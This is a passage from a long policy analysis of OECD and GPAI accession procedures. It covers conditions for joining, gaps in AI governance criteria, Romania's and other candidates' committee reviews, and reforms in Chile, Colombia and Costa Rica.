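A country can also join the OECD's work on AI through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that promotes responsible AI with help from more than 500 experts. Fifteen founding members launched GPAI in 2020, and in July 2024 it merged its work with the OECD's under the GPAI name. The OECD (2024) counted 44 member countries in the partnership at the time and said it hoped to welcome more, including developing economies.

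The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* sets three conditions for new members. A country must:

- adhere to the AI Recommendation;
- show that it plays an active part in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights, at home and abroad;
- show that it can nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute.

An interested government emails the Secretariat, which makes a preliminary check and may invite it to fill in an application form. The Secretariat passes the form unchanged to the existing members, who decide by consensus. An exchange of letters between the country and the OECD completes the process. The country must also pay €20,000 a year.

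The merger made GPAI harder to join. GPAI used to admit members by a two-thirds majority, and a country that had not adhered to the AI Recommendation could endorse a separate list of principles instead. Applicants must now adhere to the Recommendation, and any member can block them. The merger proposal (OECD, 2024) also put the members of both organisations on an equal footing, which gave a veto to OECD countries that had never joined the original partnership.

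Existing members did not have to meet the new conditions. India, Senegal and Serbia kept their seats, although none of them was an adherent in December 2023. Newcomers therefore accept a standard that some of the countries judging them may not have accepted.

Only two countries, Malta and Saudi Arabia, have joined since the merger. The OECD records their entry in February 2026, which brought the total to 46 countries plus the European Union. Saudi Arabia had adhered to the AI Recommendation just eight months earlier. That speed is understandable for an advisory partnership with low fees, but it means members accepted a country's commitment to AI "grounded in human rights" without anything like a committee review.

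Of the eight candidates for OECD membership, only Argentina and Brazil belong to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). GPAI membership is a poor guide to how much scrutiny a country's AI policy has had. Romania's policy has been through a full committee review although Romania is not a member, while Saudi Arabia, which is a member, has had no such review.

The table compares the two AI routes with full accession.

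| | Adhering to the AI Recommendation | Joining GPAI | Joining the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments on AI | The AI Recommendation | The AI Recommendation, an active role and suitable experts | The AI Recommendation, with all other OECD instruments |
| Main evidence | The government's own commitment | An application form | Self-assessment, interviews, Secretariat reports and committee hearings |
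| Changes to national law before entry | None required | None required | Any that a committee considers essential |
| Decision | No examination of laws required | Consensus of GPAI members | Unanimous vote of the OECD Council |
| Checks afterwards | Surveys of governments and periodic reports | Conditions continue to apply, but with no published review procedure | Post-accession reports and ordinary committee work |

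Full accession is by far the strictest of the three, mainly because people other than the applicant gather part of the evidence. Its disadvantage for AI policy is that AI is only a small part of a very large examination. A government is unlikely to be denied OECD membership over AI policy alone, and a committee that pressed too hard on it would delay the review of some 25 other subjects.

### What none of these tests measures

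The AI Recommendation applies to all AI, from a bank's credit software to the most capable models, so an applicant can pass any of the three tests without answering some basic questions about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

One such question is whether the government can control a developer in an emergency. Since 2024 the Recommendation has called for mechanisms to override or decommission harmful systems, but it does not address whether a public authority can order a company to use them. A country might rely entirely on the company's judgement. It also does not address whether the state can delay a release or require a developer to report a dangerous test result.

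Model evaluation also gets little attention. The Recommendation includes testing in the AI system life cycle and suggests that governments provide controlled environments for trying out and scaling up new systems, but these environments mostly help companies bring products to market. Checking whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack takes specialist staff, access to the model and usually the developer's cooperation, and a country can meet every published condition without any of these.

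Computing power appears only as something countries need more of. The Recommendation calls on governments to foster it as part of their infrastructure, and the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* examines whether countries have enough to carry out their strategies. A regulator concerned with safety would also want to know who operates the country's largest data centres and what they are training there.

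The last omission is that no published condition mentions the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A reviewer could still ask about stolen weights under the OECD's Recommendations on digital security or its fourth AI principle, which requires systems to be secure.

The Digital Policy Committee could raise all four matters without a change to the roadmap, because its list of Core Principles is open. It has had little reason to do so, since none of the eight candidates is home to a leading frontier developer. Bulgaria, for example, would have little to report about how it supervises one. The omissions would be far more serious in a body that had to judge the countries where these developers are based.

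The OECD's recent work has not filled these gaps. In February, the OECD (2026) published an index that measures national AI capabilities and tracks how far countries have implemented the AI Recommendation. It combines existing and new indicators, and each component is scored from 0 to 1. Reviewers can use it to compare countries while relying less on governments' descriptions of themselves. However, a country could do well on capability by training researchers and building data centres while doing very little about control.

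In November 2025, the Digital Policy Committee approved a paper on chips, prepared jointly for it and the committee on industry, as analysis rather than as a condition of entry (OECD, 2025). In April 2026, the OECD advised the United Nations on its new dialogue about AI governance and stressed that national approaches need to be compatible.

The closest thing to a standard for frontier developers is a G7 code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which is not part of the accession process. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, the OECD principles contributed to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced the code. It is addressed to developers, so a candidate's government does not have to show that any company follows it.

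## Completing the reviews and the Council's decision

The committees review a candidate in parallel, and the Council receives their formal opinions as one package after the last committee has adopted its own. The OECD set out this rule in Indonesia's roadmap, which follows the model of the 2022 roadmaps. The Council therefore still cannot act on the Digital Policy Committee's opinion on Romania, which the committee adopted in November 2024.

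Under the package rule, the Council can't vote on a candidate until it has all 25 committee opinions, so the timing of the decision depends on the slowest committee. An excellent record on education can't make up for a weak bribery law, because each committee has to be satisfied in its own field. The Council discusses progress regularly during the reviews, so ambassadors know roughly where each country stands, but they don't have to take a position on 25 separate opinions over several years.

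The drawback is that early opinions can become outdated. The one on Romania's digital policy is already more than two years old. The Secretariat checks the candidate's position on newer legal instruments, but the roadmap has no procedure for reopening a review if a later parliament repeals the reform that satisfied the committee. The Council could still take the repeal into account, because when it decides it may consider "any other relevant information".

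### From the last opinion to membership

When all the reviews are complete, the candidate's government sends the Secretary-General its Final Statement. This is mostly standard text in which the government accepts the OECD Convention, the internal rules and the legal instruments, with any agreed reservations. The government also says which optional bodies it will join, such as the International Energy Agency, and agrees to name a senior official who will be responsible for progress after accession.

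In the last item of the Final Statement, the government may add any undertakings that seem appropriate after the discussions on its membership. If an existing member wanted one more promise before it voted, the government would probably make it here.

The Secretary-General then gives the Council four documents: the Final Statement, the committees' opinions, a report on legal instruments that no committee reviewed, and a general report with a recommendation on whether to invite the country. The recommendation is not binding, but many ambassadors will presumably start from it, since few will read 25 technical opinions closely. The Secretary-General is also not a neutral judge, because his staff have spent years helping the candidate pass and he may want the enlargement to succeed.

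Article 16 of the OECD Convention requires the Council to be unanimous when it invites a country to join. In most Council votes a member can abstain, and the decision then applies to the other members. On an invitation, a member may abstain only if the whole Council agrees. A government with doubts about a candidate therefore has to support it, block it or ask the other 37 members for permission to abstain, which gives the government a reason to settle its objections before the vote.

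If the Council votes in favour, the country and the OECD sign an Accession Agreement, which combines the Final Statement with the Council's decision. The OECD publishes the agreement, which makes the country's commitments public. From then on, the country may attend Council meetings but cannot take part in decisions, and it must adhere to each new legal instrument the OECD adopts.

Ratification is the last stage, and its length varies. Slovenia, Latvia and Lithuania became members within about two months of their invitations, while Estonia took seven months, Costa Rica a year and Colombia almost two years. Under Indonesia's roadmap, the country is to complete its domestic procedures "swiftly", and the Council can call a discussion if there is an unexpected delay. At that point, the Council can threaten little beyond withdrawing an invitation that all its members have just supported.

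### Romania's timetable

Romania has come closest to completing a package, so its dates give the best picture of how the reviews end.

| Date | Formal opinions | Time since the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2022 | 0 | – |
| About April 2025 | 13 | 34 months |
| January 2026 | 18 | 43 months |
| 26 February 2026 | 21 | 44½ months |
| 2 April 2026 | 24 | Almost 46 months |
| 7 December 2026 | 24 | Almost 54 months |

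The thirteenth opinion, on corporate governance, followed an amendment to the ordinance on state-owned enterprises, according to CE Report's *Romania Advances in OECD Accession Process*. Until then Romania had received an opinion about every two and a half months, but they came much faster in early 2026. Dumitrescu's *Romania obtains 21st approval for OECD accession out of 25 necessary* reported that the twenty-first, on financial markets, arrived on 26 February. The Public Governance Committee's opinion followed a day later, and Agerpres' *Romania secures 22nd OECD formal opinion, three more steps to go* (2026) quotes Niculescu calling it one of the most complex. The Investment Committee adopted the twenty-fourth on 2 April, according to Dumitrescu's *Romania receives 24th favorable opinion out of 25 needed to join OECD*. Romania had received four opinions in five weeks, but it has received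 none in the eight months since.

The rush came because Romania's reviews had been running in parallel for years and many finished at about the same time, not because the country had suddenly become better at reform. When Romania had 20 opinions, 24 of the 25 committees had already evaluated it at least once, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *OECD accession Exim Banca Românească strengthens Romania's credibility*. A count of opinions therefore understates a candidate's pace in the early years and overstates it near the end, and it doesn't show how hard the remaining opinions will be to obtain.

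A candidate can also receive a favourable opinion when its economy is performing poorly. Romania's twenty-third opinion rested on an economic survey in which the OECD (2026) forecast growth of only 1.0% and inflation of 6.6% for the year. The survey also warned that the public finances had deteriorated significantly, according to *Finance Ministry secures third opinion in OECD accession process, says Minister Nazare* (Lupășteanu, 2026). Finance minister Alexandru Nazare stressed that the survey's recommendations were options and that Romania alone would decide which to follow. The committee could give its opinion before Romania brought its deficit under control, and the government was still aiming for a deficit of 6.2% that year.

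### The missing opinion on trade

Radio Romania International's *Romania's accession to the OECD* (2026) lists trade as the only chapter still open in early June, when the acting foreign minister, Oana Țoiu, was in Paris for the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. This is consistent with the fields that Gheorghe listed in September as having formal opinions, which include investment, agriculture and taxation, but not trade.

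Despite President Dan's announcement that month, Gheorghe counted only 24 opinions in *RADR 2026*, as Țoiu had the day before in Lupițu (2026). Both expected the Council to discuss Romania again in September.

Romanian politicians' descriptions of the remaining work are hard to reconcile. In March, when two opinions were missing, Nazare called them "collateral matters" that did not directly concern Romania. That was an odd description of the investment review, which Dumitrescu counted among the most substantial stages of the process. Niculescu did not specify the "small detail" he mentioned in October. According to AGERPRES, he expected a "fully empowered" government to resolve it, so it presumably does concern Romania.

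Two explanations seem possible, though both are guesses. One is that the European Union sets tariffs and negotiates trade agreements for its members, so a government outside it might use Romania's review to complain about a rule that Romania cannot change. But Latvia and Lithuania were EU members too, and both completed their accession. The other is export credit, the loans and guarantees with which governments support their exporters. In Indonesia's roadmap, the Trade Committee carries out its review together with the working party on export credits. Romania has its own state bank for export credit, which would fit Niculescu's hint that the solution lies in Bucharest.

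The reference to a fully empowered government makes sense because, under Romanian law, an interim government may only handle routine business and cannot issue ordinances or introduce bills. Țoiu was an interim minister in June and still was at the end of August, so for at least the summer Romania had limited power to fix anything that needed a legal change. By mid-November Niculescu was prime minister, but he was still reporting 24 opinions (Europa FM, *Premierul Luca Niculescu, despre aderarea României la OCDE*, 2026).

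On 7 December he went to Paris. His programme included lunch with Cormann, a conference on sustainable investment and a speech to the Council, according to Lupu's *Pe ultima sută de metri pentru aderarea la OCDE* (2026). Lupu still counted 24 opinions that morning. Niculescu wrote afterwards that he and Cormann had discussed how Romania could join "as soon as possible". His message, quoted in Agerpres' *Premierul a discutat cu Mathias Cormann despre perspectivele procesului de aderare* (2026), contains no date and mentions no invitation.

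Romania had hoped to be a member by the end of 2026. That is now practically impossible because it still needs the trade opinion, a Final Statement, a vote and ratification. In March, Cormann said an invitation could come in the summer. Based on past dates, the next likely time is the spring of 2027, since seven of the eight invitations since 2007 came in May, close to the annual ministerial meeting. Chile was invited in December, though, so the Council doesn't have to wait for that meeting.

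### Why Romania moved ahead of Bulgaria and Croatia

Romania and Bulgaria received their roadmaps on the same day, and in the spring of 2025 each had completed 13 reviews. Over the next twelve months Romania received eleven opinions, while Bulgaria completed five more reviews, bringing its total to 18 out of 25 in May 2026. Most of Bulgaria's remaining work that year depended on new laws.

Elections are the obvious explanation. Bulgaria held four parliamentary elections between October 2022 and October 2024, and it was preparing for another when Cormann listed the missing reforms in February 2026. A parliament that dissolves every few months has little time to pass waste legislation, and although a caretaker government can correspond with a committee, it cannot pass the bills the committee wants.

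But Romania also had plenty of political trouble. Its constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024, and the country voted again the following May. The committees kept issuing opinions because the people and institutions responsible for the reforms stayed in place. Niculescu coordinated the process from September 2022 until he became prime minister, and he gave credit to all the prime ministers and coalition parties of those four years. Parliament had a special committee that made sure OECD bills passed, while the Secretariat was still advising Bulgaria's parliament to create one.

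Romanian governments can also legislate by ordinance, as they did for the tax review, without waiting for parliament to pass an ordinary bill. This was useful because accession required many small legal changes. When President Dan nominated Niculescu in October, he said that the accession process had led the country to draft or amend about 100 legal acts, according to Mediafax's *Cel mai mare proiect coordonat de Luca Niculescu* (2026). That is about two a month between the roadmap and the twenty-fourth opinion.

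Croatia's government has had more continuity than either of the others, with Andrej Plenković as prime minister since 2016. Yet in October Niculescu ranked Romania first among the eight candidates, and so ahead of Croatia. He gave no figure for Croatia, and he had reason to praise his own country's record. If he was right, a stable government does not guarantee faster progress. Croatia may have given the OECD a lower priority at the start, when it was preparing to adopt the euro and enter the Schengen area on the same day in January 2023.

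Committee calendars seem to matter less than national parliaments. A committee that meets twice a year can delay a country by six months if a law passes just after a meeting. Written procedures and online meetings can shorten that wait, but the OECD cannot make up for the lack of a parliamentary majority in Bulgaria. The calendars could become a bigger problem as the newer candidates advance, because eight countries with about 25 reviews each need some 200 reviews in all, on top of the committees' ordinary work.

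### The other five candidates

The remaining candidates are all at the stage of committee reviews, although some have been there much longer than others.

| Country | Initial Memorandum | Time since then, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30 September 2022 | 50 months |
| Peru | 7 June 2023 | 42 months |
| Indonesia | June 2025 | 18 months |
| Argentina | November 2025 | 13 months |
| Thailand | 8 December 2025 | 12 months |

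Brazil was one of the quickest countries to submit its memorandum, but its government changed three months later. President Jair Bolsonaro had made accession a foreign policy goal, while his successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, showed much less interest in it. A government that isn't keen to join has little reason to seek votes in Congress for a committee's recommendations. The OECD can do little to speed up the process, because its main sanction is to delay membership, which such a government isn't pursuing.

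Peru has kept pursuing accession under successive presidents, two of whom Congress removed between December 2022 and October 2025. It aimed to finish the evaluations and reforms in 2026 but is still a candidate with the year almost over.

It is too early to judge the pace of the reviews for Argentina, Indonesia and Thailand. At a comparable point, about a year after its memorandum, Peru had completed only the first of two discussions of its regulatory policy. Argentina faces the clearest risk because its candidacy depends heavily on President Javier Milei, whose term ends in December 2027. If Argentina needed as long as Romania has taken since its roadmap, the reviews would continue until the autumn of 2028, under whoever wins the next election.

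### Russia's suspended accession

Russia's accession process ended for a reason outside every committee's field, unlike the delays so far, which had causes a committee could recognise, such as an unpassed law or an unanswered question.

The four countries that began talks alongside Russia in 2007 had all joined by the end of 2010. Russia continued with the reviews and joined the Anti-Bribery Convention in 2012. In March 2014, as Russian forces took control of Crimea, the Council postponed Russia's accession process. It ended the process almost eight years later, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

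The technical work stopped because the members decided not to continue, and no committee had to find that Russia's competition law or chemical safety rules had become worse. During the long postponement, Russia could still take part in some OECD committees, evidently because the OECD found Russian officials useful in discussions of tax or statistics long after it had stopped considering Russia a future member. The Council suspended Russia's participation in March 2022.

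The reviews still made a difference. Russia had been a candidate for nearly seven years when the Council stopped the process, and it had not completed the reviews. If the committees had reviewed Russia as quickly as Estonia, the Council might have had to vote on its membership well before 2014. The OECD Convention lets a member withdraw with a year's notice, but it has no clause for expelling one. Because the reviews were slow, the members could still refuse Russia when they had a political reason to.

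### Indonesia and Israel

In Indonesia's case, by contrast, a political obstacle was visible before the reviews began. When the Council opened talks in February 2024, Indonesia had no diplomatic relations with Israel, which joined the OECD in 2010 and can therefore veto Indonesia's accession.

In the roadmap's only sentence on such disputes, the OECD asks that disagreements between two countries not delay an accession and that the countries settle them in a "like-minded and constructive" spirit. Indonesia can read the first request as a promise that Israel will not delay its application, while Israel can read the second as an instruction to Indonesia to establish relations. The sentence doesn't specify which country must act first or what happens if neither does.

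In April 2024 Israeli media reported that Cormann had given Israel's foreign minister a clearer answer, saying that Indonesia would have to establish diplomatic relations with all OECD members before the Council decided on its membership. Indonesia's foreign ministry denied planning to open relations with Israel. In May 2025 President Prabowo Subianto said that Indonesia would be ready to recognise Israel once Israel recognised a Palestinian state. Indonesia's economic ministries, which have to carry out much of the accession work, have no control over that condition.

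The OECD has a practical argument for insisting on some kind of relationship between members. Members examine one another, visit one another's capitals and send delegates to meetings hosted by other members. In October 2025 Indonesia refused visas to Israeli gymnasts due to compete at the world championships in Jakarta. An OECD member that treated Israeli tax officials the same way could not participate fully in peer review. But this argument would justify requiring a guarantee of entry for delegates, which is a much smaller demand than full diplomatic relations.

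None of the 26 committees is responsible for examining Indonesia's dispute with Israel, so Indonesia could amend every law they object to and still not receive an invitation. It could also reach an understanding with Israel during the reviews, in which case the dispute would not have harmed its bid. Indonesia submitted its memorandum only 18 months ago, so both governments have time, and neither gains much by making a concession years before the vote.

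### Political objections and technical reviews

The cases of Russia and Indonesia support the view that member governments decide on accession and the committee reviews are secondary. The rules support it too, since a single member can refuse a candidate without finding fault with the committees' work.

Romania's experience suggests the opposite. The country has had strong political support. Niculescu calls Cormann a firm supporter of its accession. Cruceru (2026) reports in *România, la un pas de aderarea la OCDE* that Niculescu thanked American partners in November for four years of constant support and for advice on particular points. Romania's president and foreign minister both expected progress in the Council in September. Yet one missing opinion has kept the country waiting since April. The Council can amend a roadmap, so it could presumably drop the requirement if all the members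 agreed, but it has not done so.

The Council has invited all eight countries that completed the modern procedure, and Russia never reached that stage. Governments may be reluctant to vote against a country that their own officials have already approved in about 25 committees. But it may also be that governments with serious objections raise them earlier, and eight cases are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

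Governments can easily raise objections before the Council decides, because their own officials sit on the committees. A government that wanted to delay a candidate, or to obtain a commercial concession from it, would not need to use its veto in public. Its delegate could ask for another round of questions in a closed session, and the delay would look like an unfinished technical review.

The reviews limit this kind of pressure because a delegate has to connect an objection to a legal instrument or a best practice, and other delegates can say that the connection is weak. It is therefore harder to delay a country's accession over an old quarrel in a meeting about fisheries subsidies than in a meeting of ambassadors. On the evidence so far, the committees have the most influence over when a country joins and which laws it changes first, and much less over whether the members want it to join.

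The Trade Committee's opinion on Romania may show what kind of obstacle has been delaying it. If the opinion follows a new Romanian law or ordinance in the committee's field, the delay was probably technical. If it arrives with no visible change in Romania, or if the Final Statement contains an unexpected promise to one of the members, a bargain between governments is the more likely explanation.

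## What the reviews have changed in candidate countries

Chile's laws show the effect of committee demands more clearly than those of most other candidates. In 2009, its last year as a candidate, Chile passed six laws in fields that OECD committees were examining. The Council invited it to join that December.

### Chile's laws of 2009

| Law | Date | Main change | Reviewing body |
|---|---|---|---|
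| 20,341 | April | Heavier penalties for bribing foreign officials | Working Group on Bribery |
| 20,371 | August | Chilean courts can try Chileans for foreign bribery committed abroad | Working Group on Bribery |
| 20,382 | September | More protection for minority shareholders and a better definition of independent directors | Steering Group on Corporate Governance |
| 20,392 | October | A new board for Codelco, the state copper company | Steering Group on Corporate Governance |
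| 20,393 | December | Companies can face criminal charges for bribery | Working Group on Bribery |
| 20,406 | December | The tax authority can obtain bank information | Committee on Fiscal Affairs |

The dates for company law and Codelco are those of Congress's approval, and the others are dates of publication.

The best-documented case is the law on companies' liability for bribery. Chile ratified the Anti-Bribery Convention in 2001, and the Working Group on Bribery first reviewed its legislation in 2004. According to the OECD's *Review of Implementation of the Convention and 1997 Recommendation*, the group found in 2007 that Chile had acted on none of the group's recommendations on company liability, penalties, jurisdiction or bank secrecy.

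In October 2007 the group repeated these demands and, exceptionally, scheduled another review of Chile's legislation for a year later. Chilean prosecutors still could not convict a company of bribery, because companies could not be held criminally liable at all (OECD 2007). The Council adopted Chile's accession roadmap the following month, and the new law followed two years later. It applies to private companies and to state enterprises, including Codelco and the state bank, according to the translation of the group's next report by Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2009).

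Chile ignored a written demand for three years, then met it in the month the OECD invited it to join. Its treaty obligation dated from 2001, so that alone cannot explain the timing. The extra review in 2008 may have helped, but Chile had a much stronger reason to act once the same group's opinion could delay its membership.

The link between the OECD and the two corporate governance laws is weaker. The OECD's roadmap for Chile included a review by the Steering Group on Corporate Governance, and Congress passed the company law just before that review ended. The Codelco law removed cabinet ministers from the company's board, a typical OECD demand. But a government might want better shareholder protection or a more professional copper company anyway, and there was no earlier deadlock to show that candidacy made the difference.

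Chile relaxed bank secrecy to join the OECD, but the change met one committee's demand and not another's. Law 20,406 gave the tax authority the access to bank information it needed to answer requests from tax authorities abroad. The Working Group on Bribery wanted easier access for prosecutors investigating foreign bribery, and was still asking for it five years later.

### Enforcement in Chile

Chile changed its foreign bribery laws much faster than it began to enforce them. The OECD's bribery group reported in *Progress made but Chile should better detect and thoroughly investigate foreign bribery* (2014) that only one of Chile's foreign bribery cases had come to light through domestic sources. The group asked Chile to clarify the law on company liability, improve intelligence gathering and ensure that economic or diplomatic interests did not influence prosecutors.

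Three years later, the group praised Chile's progress in detecting and investigating cases but urged it to pass two more bills, one on corruption and one to ease bank secrecy (Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OECD acknowledges legislative advances in Chile's fight against corruption*, 2017). In a later follow-up, the OECD noted some first steps to speed up prosecutors' access to financial information but still considered access an obstacle. It also called Chile's efforts on company liability insufficient.

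By 2024 Chile was reporting further measures to the group, including a two-page leaflet for businesses on preventing foreign bribery (OECD). Chile's main legal reform was by then more than 14 years old, and a leaflet is weak evidence of enforcement, though it may help companies that want to obey the law.

The 2009 law was still a necessary first step, because prosecutors cannot charge a company with a crime that does not exist in law. The accession review secured the law within two years, but the group has spent much longer trying to get Chile to use it.

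### What Colombia changed before its invitation

Colombia was a candidate from 2013 until its invitation in May 2018. In a statement reprinted in Scoop's *OECD Welcomes Colombia As Its 37th Member*, the OECD credited the country with reforms to labour policy, the justice system, state-owned enterprises, bribery law and trade, and with new national policies on industrial chemicals and waste.

Colombia dealt with the demands about state enterprises before the OECD invited it to join. Government ministers left the companies' boards, the financial regulator gained powers, and the government revised the national code of corporate governance and prepared its first annual report on state enterprises, according to Colombia Reports. The Council did not ask Colombia to report on state enterprises after joining, which suggests that the committee was satisfied.

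The trade demands mostly concerned goods that existing members wanted to sell in Colombia. Foreign distillers had complained that Colombia's departments, its regional governments, charged more for imported spirits than for local ones. Colombia told the committee that Law 1816 of 2016 had ended this practice. The committee accepted the law but asked for later reports on whether every department applied it.

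Colombia promised to decide whether a drug was safe to sell without waiting for a decision on its price. This can get new medicines to patients sooner, but it also weakens the government's position when it negotiates the price, so the reform may not benefit Colombia overall. The countries with the largest drug companies are OECD members, so the committee had a commercial interest in the promise as well as a policy argument for it.

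Colombia also had to report on any "declaration of public interest" for a medicine, a procedure it can use to control drug prices. In 2021 it was considering a request for a compulsory licence for hepatitis C treatments, which would let other manufacturers make the patented drugs. The Trade Committee ended its monitoring in 2022. In 2024 Colombia granted its first compulsory licence, for an HIV drug. By then it no longer had to explain such steps to the committee. The licence did not break a commitment, because Colombia had promised only to report them.

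Colombia updated its copyright law in July 2018, two months after the OECD invited it to join, and joined the World Trade Organization's agreement on customs procedures in August 2020.

### Post-accession reports

When the Council invites a country to join, it can name committees to which the country must report after joining, and set the subjects and dates. Every country that began accession talks in 2007 or later and then joined has had to report in this way. Latvia finished reporting in 2018, two years after it became a member. The OECD publishes an annual summary of progress only for Colombia, Costa Rica, Latvia and Lithuania, whose accession agreements require one (OECD). Chile has no such summary, so the bribery group's monitoring is the best public check on its reforms.

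Colombia has to report to seven committees. The table shows their requirements and the position the OECD (2023) described in its third annual summary.

| Committee | Reports required | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment Policy | By the end of 2018 or 2020, on 11 legal instruments | Reports due on three instruments |
| Chemicals | In 2021 | Complete for eight instruments, second report due on two |
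| Public Governance | Every year for five years | Continuing |
| Regulatory Policy | Within two years, and after five if necessary | Next report due by 2025 |
| Employment, Labour and Social Affairs | Every year, with Secretariat reports after two, four, six and eight years | Continuing |
| Trade | At every meeting for two years | Closed in 2022 |
| Fisheries | Within two years | Continuing |

Two other committees, for tax and for insurance and pensions, followed up on one instrument each and have finished.

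The Trade Committee set Colombia the most demanding schedule and was among the first to finish. Trade officials could check most of the results easily, since a foreign distiller will complain if a Colombian department still overcharges it, and this probably helped. The committee ended its review because Colombia had made "sufficient progress", while noting that better regulation, procurement and copyright enforcement would take years more work.

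The environmental reports show that deadlines weaken after accession. Colombia had asked for until the end of 2018 to implement the OECD's binding Decision on waste moved across borders for recovery. Five years after that date, the committee could only invite Colombia to report "as soon as feasible".

The Regulatory Policy Committee asked Colombia to make public consultation compulsory for all national institutions. Colombia published guidance and trained officials, but by 2022 it had not made consultation compulsory everywhere. When the same committee's review of Peru ended, Peru was still a candidate and had similarly provided training but not finished its rules.

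### Labour rights in Colombia

The Employment, Labour and Social Affairs Committee postponed more than the other committees. Its 2018 formal opinion on Colombia left four large problems for later: informal work, enforcement of labour law, collective bargaining and crimes against trade unionists. The committee accepted Colombia even though the country was one of the most dangerous in the world for union members.

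The OECD has monitored Colombia unusually thoroughly. Colombia has released a report every year since 2021, and the Secretariat completed its third assessment in April 2026 after consulting ministries, prosecutors, unions, employers and civil society groups. The OECD also sent a draft to its trade union and business advisory bodies for comment. Outsiders can therefore correct the assessment before the committee adopts it, which they could not do with the accession reports on Peru and Bulgaria.

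The assessment includes enforcement figures from before and after accession. The inspection figures come from the OECD's *Labour law enforcement* (2026), and the figures on killings come from its *Crimes against trade unionists* (2026).

| | Before membership | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour inspectors | 856 (2017) | 1,130 |
| Inspectors with permanent civil service posts | 68 (2017) | 539 |
| Preliminary inquiries by inspectors | About 19,000 (2017) | About 7,200 |
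| Procedures to impose a penalty | 3,177 (2017) | 510 |
| Trade unionists killed | 32 (2018) | 12 |

The committee had asked Colombia to give permanent posts to inspectors who had passed the civil service exam. Colombia did so, and their number rose to 600 in 2020. The committee also asked for more inspections and investigations. Visits in response to complaints rose from about 3,500 in 2020 to more than 11,700 in 2025, but inquiries have fallen by more than 60% since 2017 and penalty procedures by more than 80%.

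Inspectors imposed fines worth €5.2 million in 2025, up from €3.1 million in 2023, and a new fund returns the money to the inspectorate. The government has also focused on a few prominent companies, so fewer cases could still be a strong deterrent. The OECD was nevertheless concerned that the fall in investigations weakens deterrence.

The decline in killings is hard to credit to the OECD because the level of violence depends heavily on armed groups and the state of the peace process. The committee's influence is easier to look for in the work of prosecutors, who have a special strategy for these murders. By 2020 they had made progress in about half the cases, compared with about 30% for homicides in general. Of the 138 killings since 2017 that ordinary prosecutors have handled, 25 had led to a sentence by November 2025.

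Colombian prosecutors have not had similar success in protecting the right to organise. Between 2017 and November 2025 they received 1,722 complaints of crimes against freedom of assembly and association but obtained no convictions. The OECD blames this largely on a compulsory conciliation stage, in which a settlement ends the case. The committee asked Colombia to evaluate that stage in 2018, and the International Labour Organization's experts have since made a similar request.

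Colombia was slow to change its rules on collective bargaining. The committee wanted it to regulate industry-wide bargaining and abolish "collective pacts", which employers sign with non-union workers and sometimes use to draw people out of unions. The government included both changes in a 2023 bill, but the House of Representatives removed them. Colombia introduced industry-wide bargaining in the private sector by decree in March 2026, almost eight years after the formal opinion, according to the OECD's *Collective bargaining* (2026). Collective pacts remain legal, and employers have signed about 150 a year since 2017.

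The committee may have had little influence even on the reforms that match its requests. President Gustavo Petro, who took office in 2022, had campaigned for stronger labour rights and had his own reasons to pass the 2025 labour law. He disagreed with the OECD on the minimum wage, which the committee considered very high relative to other pay. The committee had suggested bringing it down gradually, but Colombia raised it by 23% in January 2026.

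Informal work has declined, but the decline began before the country became a candidate. The OECD's *Executive summary* of the 2026 assessment reports that the share of workers not contributing to a pension fell from 70% in 2011 to 57% in 2025. The improvement stopped in mid-2024. The OECD warned that the new labour law had made formal employment more expensive, so a law that satisfies one of the committee's demands may make another harder to meet.

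### Costa Rica and Romania

Costa Rica's reforms followed a similar pattern to Chile's. It joined the Anti-Bribery Convention in 2017, made companies liable for bribery in June 2019 and strengthened its competition authorities later that year. The OECD Council invited it to become a member in May 2020. The two 2019 laws came late in the process and are in fields where the OECD commonly asks candidates for changes.

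Colombia asked for more time on nine chemicals instruments, and Costa Rica also postponed much of its work on chemicals. Chemical regulation may be especially easy to postpone because it requires laboratories, company data and trained staff as well as a law. The OECD published summaries of Costa Rica's progress in 2022 and 2023, before the chemicals report was due in 2024, so they could not show whether the country had used the extra time well.

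The broadest claim for the process is the Romanian president's count of about 100 legal acts, reported by Mediafax. The figure is plausible for 25 parallel reviews, and at least two of the changes, on tax procedure and state-owned enterprises, are clearly connected to a committee. But the total gives a technical correction the same weight as a major reform. Romania also has to change its laws to comply with EU rules, so the same act could count towards both OECD and EU requirements.

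### Academic research on who joins

Countries that want to reform are more likely to apply to the OECD. They are also more likely to be accepted, because the Council considers an applicant's commitment to domestic reform when it chooses candidates. If these countries then reform, membership may have had no effect.

In *More than Just a Rich Country Club* (2016), the political scientist Christina Davis studied which countries join the OECD. She used a Cox model, a statistical method for estimating what makes an event happen sooner, in this case joining the OECD. She compared the income, democracy, trade, financial commitments and alliances of 150 countries from 1961 to 2011, of which 33 joined.

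An ally of the United States was about 2.3 times as likely to join the OECD in a given year as an otherwise similar non-ally. Income also had a large effect, and democracy became more important over time. Openness to trade did not help predict which countries joined, which is surprising because the OECD promotes open markets.

Davis concluded that governments treat the OECD partly as a club. Applicants want the status of belonging to a group of rich democracies, and members prefer countries that share their political outlook. She extended the argument to other organisations in her 2023 book, *Discriminatory Clubs*. According to one review, the book studies membership rules across a large dataset of international organisations. In another review, Stone notes that the book finds a strong correlation between alliances and membership. In *Who Joins the Club?*, Davis (2025) argued that membership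 depends less on technical qualifications than on alignment with powerful states.

The OECD results need some caution because 18 of the 33 countries were founding members that never went through an accession review. When Davis looked only at the 15 that joined later, the effect of alliances was larger but less certain. In that group, countries that had accepted the International Monetary Fund's rules on open payments were more than ten times as likely to join. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise estimate with seven variables. Still, the result points to the selection problem, since it suggests that later entrants had often begun to liberalise before they joined.

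Her model estimates who joins and when, so it cannot show what membership does. Davis says that the effect of membership is very hard to identify. Her case studies come closer, because they show governments making particular concessions that they had resisted:

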